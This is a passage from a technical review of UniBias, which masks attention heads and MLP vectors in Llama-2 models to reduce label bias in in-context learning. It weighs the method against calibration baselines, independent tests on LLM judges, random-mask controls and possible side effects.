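| Llama-2 13B | 72.54 | 73.06 | 72.08 | 72.56 | 75.51 |

UniBias beat the best calibration method by 1.76 points in the 7B model and 2.45 points in the 13B model. Much of its gain over the intact model comes from a few datasets. In the 7B model, SST-2, SST-5 and TREC account for 54% of the gain. In the 13B model, 44% comes from COPA, a set of 100 test questions about cause and effect, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 83.2%. The size of that increase is uncertain because the intact model's accuracy on COPA had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across prompts. Without COPA, the average gain in the 13B model falls from 3.0 points to 1.8.

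Masking also made accuracy less dependent on the prompt. In the 7B model, its standard deviation across prompts fell from 6.03 to 0.62 on SST-2 and from 12.42 to 3.17 on TREC. In separate tests that varied the choice, order or format of the demonstrations, accuracy varied by 8 to 26 points without UniBias and by less than 4 with it.

Domain-context calibration improves stability about as much as UniBias does, at least in the 7B model. Averaged over the 12 datasets, that model's standard deviation was 3.2 points with neither method and 1.6 with either one. In the 13B model, it was 3.4 points with neither, 1.8 with UniBias and 2.3 with calibration. Most of the added stability therefore doesn't require changing the model's internals.

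These prompts contain every label equally often, so they cannot show whether UniBias reduces majority-label bias. The accuracy averages don't separate prompts by their last label, so they also mix recency bias with label-name bias.

#### Heads and MLP vectors separately

Zhou and colleagues also masked only the selected heads or only the selected MLP vectors in Llama-2 7B.

| Dataset | Intact | MLP vectors only | Heads only | Both |
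|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.22 | 94.17 | 94.22 | 94.54 |
| TREC | 72.92 | 73.04 | 80.68 | 80.80 |
| SST-5 | 46.97 | 47.09 | 52.68 | 53.79 |
| AGNews | 85.59 | 85.52 | 86.25 | 88.29 |
| MNLI | 53.83 | 54.59 | 52.83 | 54.97 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.07 | 68.39 | 69.69 | 70.46 |

Attention heads account for more of the average gain, and for nearly all of the gain on TREC and SST-5. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, masking only the heads reduced accuracy by one point. The drop is less than half the standard deviation across prompts, so it may be noise.

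The effects of masking heads and masking MLP vectors are not additive. On AGNews, masking the heads gained 0.7 points and masking the MLP vectors lost 0.1, but masking both gained 2.7. The effect of switching off one component can depend on which others are already off, as in the experiments that removed groups of suppressing heads.

### Do the masks transfer to other tasks?

If a few heads cause label bias in general, the same mask should work on many tasks. A mask that needs a new search for every prompt might instead be fitting an offset to that prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested this by masking eight heads that their method had often selected in Llama-2 7B. Two are in layer 16, two in layer 18, three in layer 19 and one in layer 25. One of the layer 16 heads, head 29, attends mostly to the last demonstration.

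The fixed mask contains no MLP vectors, so the fairest comparison is with masks that contain only heads chosen for the task. The table combines results from two of their experiments.

| Task | Intact | Eight fixed heads | Heads chosen for the task | Full UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.22 | 94.32 | 94.22 | 94.54 |
| MR | 89.37 | 92.43 | 92.61 | 92.19 |
| TREC | 72.92 | 77.60 | 80.68 | 80.80 |
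| MMLU | 41.73 | 44.20 | 44.67 | 44.83 |
| RTE | 66.21 | 67.37 | 66.55 | 67.65 |
| COPA | 67.60 | 68.00 | 68.50 | 69.00 |
| Average | 70.84 | 73.98 | 74.54 | 74.84 |

The eight fixed heads gave 79% of the full method's average gain, and 85% of the gain from heads chosen for each task. This is the strongest evidence for a shared source of bias. Templates and label words vary across the tasks, so the benefit can't depend entirely on one prompt's wording. But SST-2 and TREC provide more than 60% of the gain from the fixed heads. SST-2 and MR are also similar, since both involve classifying the sentiment of film reviews and use the same template.

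The experiment does not establish that the effect transfers to new tasks. Zhou and colleagues say only that their method had frequently selected these heads, and they do not name any task they held out when choosing them. Their counts of frequently selected components cover MMLU, which is also one of the six test tasks. The test questions were separate from the samples used in the search, but both may have come from the same tasks. Choosing the heads using five tasks and testing them on the sixth, then repeating this for each task, would show whether the effect transfers.

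A mask also cannot be applied directly to another model, because head 29 in layer 16 of Llama-2, for example, does not correspond to the head with the same number in a different model. The procedure for selecting which components to mask could be reused.

Research on social bias gives some reason to doubt that fixed masks transfer well. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) pruned heads and neurons that affect how models treat different groups of people. The average of its bias measure, where zero is unbiased, was about −0.31 with within-context pruning of heads and about −0.57 with cross-context pruning. The paper concludes that no universal "bias neuron" exists. However, social bias may be more varied than a preference for the word "positive", and pruning the copying neurons that Ali and colleagues found on one task did help on many others.

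### Tests on newer models

Independent tests of UniBias are rare. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, used it as a baseline for their own method, which trains a model to give the same answer whatever the order of the options. They tested for selection bias, a preference for an option's letter or position. This resembles label bias, but it depends on the order of the options rather than the order of the demonstrations.

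In four of their benchmarks, the model judges which of two responses is better, and in three it answers multiple-choice questions. They ran every question with its options in every possible order. On the judging tasks, consistency is the share of pairs for which the model makes the same choice in both orders. On multiple-choice questions, it is the share of the 24 orders that lead to the model's most common choice. The table shows their average results in percent.

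| Model | Tasks | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, UniBias | Consistency, intact | Consistency, UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Judging | 54.0 | 66.7 | 28.5 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 51.5 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Judging | 69.2 | 65.4 | 61.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Multiple choice | 63.5 | 65.3 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Judging | 76.1 | 76.4 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
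| Qwen3-32B | Multiple choice | 70.5 | 74.1 | 81.0 | 84.7 |

UniBias helped Llama a lot and Qwen3-32B a little, but it made Qwen3-8B a worse judge. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with human-checked preferences, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 66.6% and its consistency from 73.8% to 45.9%. PriDe, a calibration method that divides out a preference for option letters, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy across all seven benchmarks from 66.7% to 68.7%, while UniBias lowered it to 65.3%. On Llama, UniBias did slightly better than PriDe.

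Part of Llama's improvement may come from step-by-step reasoning rather than masking. The intact model answered directly, and Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the masked model reasoned step by step first. If it did, it should be compared with the intact model using step-by-step reasoning, which averaged 59.6% accuracy and 66.7% consistency over the seven benchmarks. With UniBias, the averages were 62.9% and 62.1%, so masking would have raised accuracy but lowered consistency.

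This test has other limitations. Zheng and colleagues had to apply UniBias to a new kind of task, and they compared it with their own method. They call the sample set for the search small but don't give its size. They also report no spread across repeated searches, so the result for Qwen3-8B could come from one unlucky mask.

Choi, Xu and Xue (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, use a related method that prunes parameters contributing to selection bias, and combine it with an extra answer option. They report higher accuracy and less selection bias in three models. Their results support the general idea of internal repair, but they do not test the components that UniBias selects.

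#### Accuracy can rise while bias gets worse

Results on JudgeBench, one of the judging benchmarks, show why accuracy alone is a poor measure of bias. After masking with UniBias, Llama's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.2%, but its consistency fell from 34.8% to 23.0%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.2%, while its consistency fell from 45.5% to 26.1%. Both models moved closer to the results of a judge that always picks the first response, which would be right exactly half the time and never consistent.

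Balancing the average logits, as UniBias does, does not guarantee that the model will choose the same response when two responses swap letters. Suppose the evidence favours one response by $s$ nats, and the model's bias towards the letter A is $p$ nats. The margin for A is $p + s$ when the better response is labelled A, and $p - s$ when it is labelled B. The model chooses the same response both times only if $s > |p|$.

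If $p$ is +1 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the average pull is zero, so the search finds no imbalance to remove. But the model is still inconsistent on every question where $s$ is below 1. Masking can also lower consistency by reducing $s$, for example by switching off heads that help compare the two responses. We can't tell from the published scores which of these happened in Qwen3-8B.

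### From better accuracy to a located cause

Zhou and colleagues attribute their gains to removing the causes of bias inside the model. A simpler explanation is that masking shifts the margin by about the right amount, and that other ways of shifting it would work nearly as well.

Let the masked components together contribute $b + d(q)$ to the margin, where $b$ is their average and $d(q)$ is their response to the query. If we ignore effects on later layers, masking changes the margin from $M(q)$ to

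$$M(q) - b - d(q).$$

Calibration subtracts only a constant, while masking also removes $d(q)$, the part of the components' contribution that varies with the query. UniBias selects components with low variance, so $d(q)$ should be small and the two repairs should have nearly the same effect. For example, if the masked components always contribute between 0.7 and 0.9 nats, subtracting 0.8 from every margin gives the same answer as masking unless the corrected margin is within 0.1 nats of zero.

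The results on SST-2 fit this explanation. Llama-2 7B reached 94.15% accuracy with domain-context calibration, 94.17% with only MLP vectors masked, 94.22% with only heads masked and 94.32% with the eight fixed heads masked. If the heads alone had caused the bias, masking only the MLP vectors should not have corrected it. The MLP vectors could be amplifying the heads' output, but accuracy does not distinguish this from two unrelated shifts of similar size.

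The TREC results are better evidence that particular heads matter. Masking heads raised accuracy to 80.68%, compared with 77.16% for domain-context calibration, while masking MLP vectors had almost no effect. However, accuracy with either UniBias or domain-context calibration varied by 3 to 4 points between prompts, so the advantage over calibration is uncertain.

#### The missing random control

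Zhou and colleagues do not report results for masking the same number of randomly chosen heads or MLP vectors. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the three selection criteria. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, random pruning raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on one task by ten points.

Some work on social bias uses the masking of random heads as a control. *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025) reports that masking selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the share of unfair answers from 57.9% to 28.5%, whereas masking random heads raised it to 68.1%. *BiasGym* (2025) also compares its selected heads with an equal number of random ones.

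One random set may not be enough for comparison, however. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) re-examined the first of these methods with a smaller set of questions that asked the model to choose between two social groups. In each model, Alam compared a selected set of ten heads with ten random sets from the same layers, excluding random sets that produced too much unusable output. Qwen-2.5-7B gave unfair answers 76% of the time when intact and 64% to 100% of the time with random heads masked. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 71% when intact and 60% to 89% with random heads masked. A single random set could therefore have made the selected heads look either helpful or harmful. None of the selected sets reduced unfairness in a way that Alam could attribute to debiasing.

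This audit does not show that UniBias fails, because choosing between social groups has little in common with preferring the label shown last. Alam also used about 60 questions to find the heads, against 2,516 in the original work, and compressed the models to 4-bit weights. But the same control would be easy to run on UniBias. On SST-2, UniBias's thresholds produced four sets of MLP vectors, and it kept the set with the most balanced logits. A fair control would draw four random sets of similar size and keep the most balanced one, because choosing the best of several sets can itself improve the balance.

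#### What the labelled samples contribute

Zhou and colleagues use the labels only to balance the samples across classes, not to check whether answers are correct. On balanced datasets, about 40 unlabelled samples per class worked about as well as 20 labelled ones. Performance levelled off at around 20 labelled samples per class, although on SST-2 a much smaller set clearly beat the unmasked model.

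Even so, this gives UniBias information that the simpler calibration methods lack: how the model responds to real queries from every class. Contextual calibration uses only the model's response to "N/A", and domain-context calibration uses its responses to strings of random words. UniBias may beat them because it estimates the offset from better data, not because masking corrects the bias better.

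One could test directly whether masking does more than correct a constant offset by subtracting each label's average logit, computed over the same 20 samples per class, from the intact model's logits. Guo and Yuan do something similar when they subtract the average margin. If this calibration matched UniBias's accuracy, the masks would add nothing to accuracy beyond correcting the offset. If UniBias were still more accurate, that would suggest that the masked components also disturb the model's response to individual queries.

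#### Unbalanced true labels

Equal average logits are a sensible target only if the samples contain each class equally often. Suppose an unbiased model has an average margin of +1.5 nats on positive reviews and −1.5 on negative ones. If 90% of the samples are positive, the average margin is

$$0.9 \times 1.5 - 0.1 \times 1.5 = 1.2 \text{ nats}.$$

A search on unlabelled samples would treat this as bias and look for components whose removal brought the average to zero. If removing them lowered every margin by 1.2, any positive review with a margin below 1.2 would be classified as "negative". Labelled samples avoid this problem because they can be chosen in equal numbers from each class, which brings the average back to zero.

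Removing a model's bias towards one label may reduce accuracy when the test queries are unbalanced. If 90% of queries are positive, the best classifier should add ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, in favour of "positive" to the evidence from the text. A model that already leans towards "positive" by 0.8 nats may then lose accuracy when UniBias or calibration with "N/A" removes the lean. Zhou and colleagues report no experiment that varies the balance of the true labels, so their results don't show how large either loss would be.

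### Costs to other abilities

Zhou and colleagues call masking the eight fixed heads a "cost-free gain", because it needs no search and adds no computation. They measured the benefit only on six classification and multiple-choice tasks, and did not check whether the masked model still writes coherent text, solves mathematics problems or finds information in long documents. Any loss of these abilities would matter most for a mask that stays on across tasks, since a mask chosen for one task can be removed afterwards.

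Accuracy on the classification tasks would not necessarily reveal the damage, because the model only has to rank a few label words, which it can do even if it can no longer write a sentence. Alam found that masking ten random heads in Qwen-2.5-7B left between 1 and 54 of 80 responses impossible to classify, depending on which heads were masked. Masking one selected set in Llama-3.1-8B appeared to reduce unfairness by 13 points, but 31% of the responses were unusable. Even when masking a selected set left most responses usable, it more than doubled their length.

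Other results show milder side effects. In *Breaking Down Bias*, a measure of how many outputs remained normal stayed at 0.98 or above after pruning, but it covers only the functions the researchers tested, and other tasks could depend on different heads. For UniBias, the closest thing to a measured side effect is Qwen3-8B's drop in performance on judging, which requires comparing two full responses. To evaluate the eight Llama-2 heads, researchers would need to mask them during open-ended writing, long-document retrieval and few-shot prompts with more demonstrations, and compare each result with the effect of masking random heads from the same layers.
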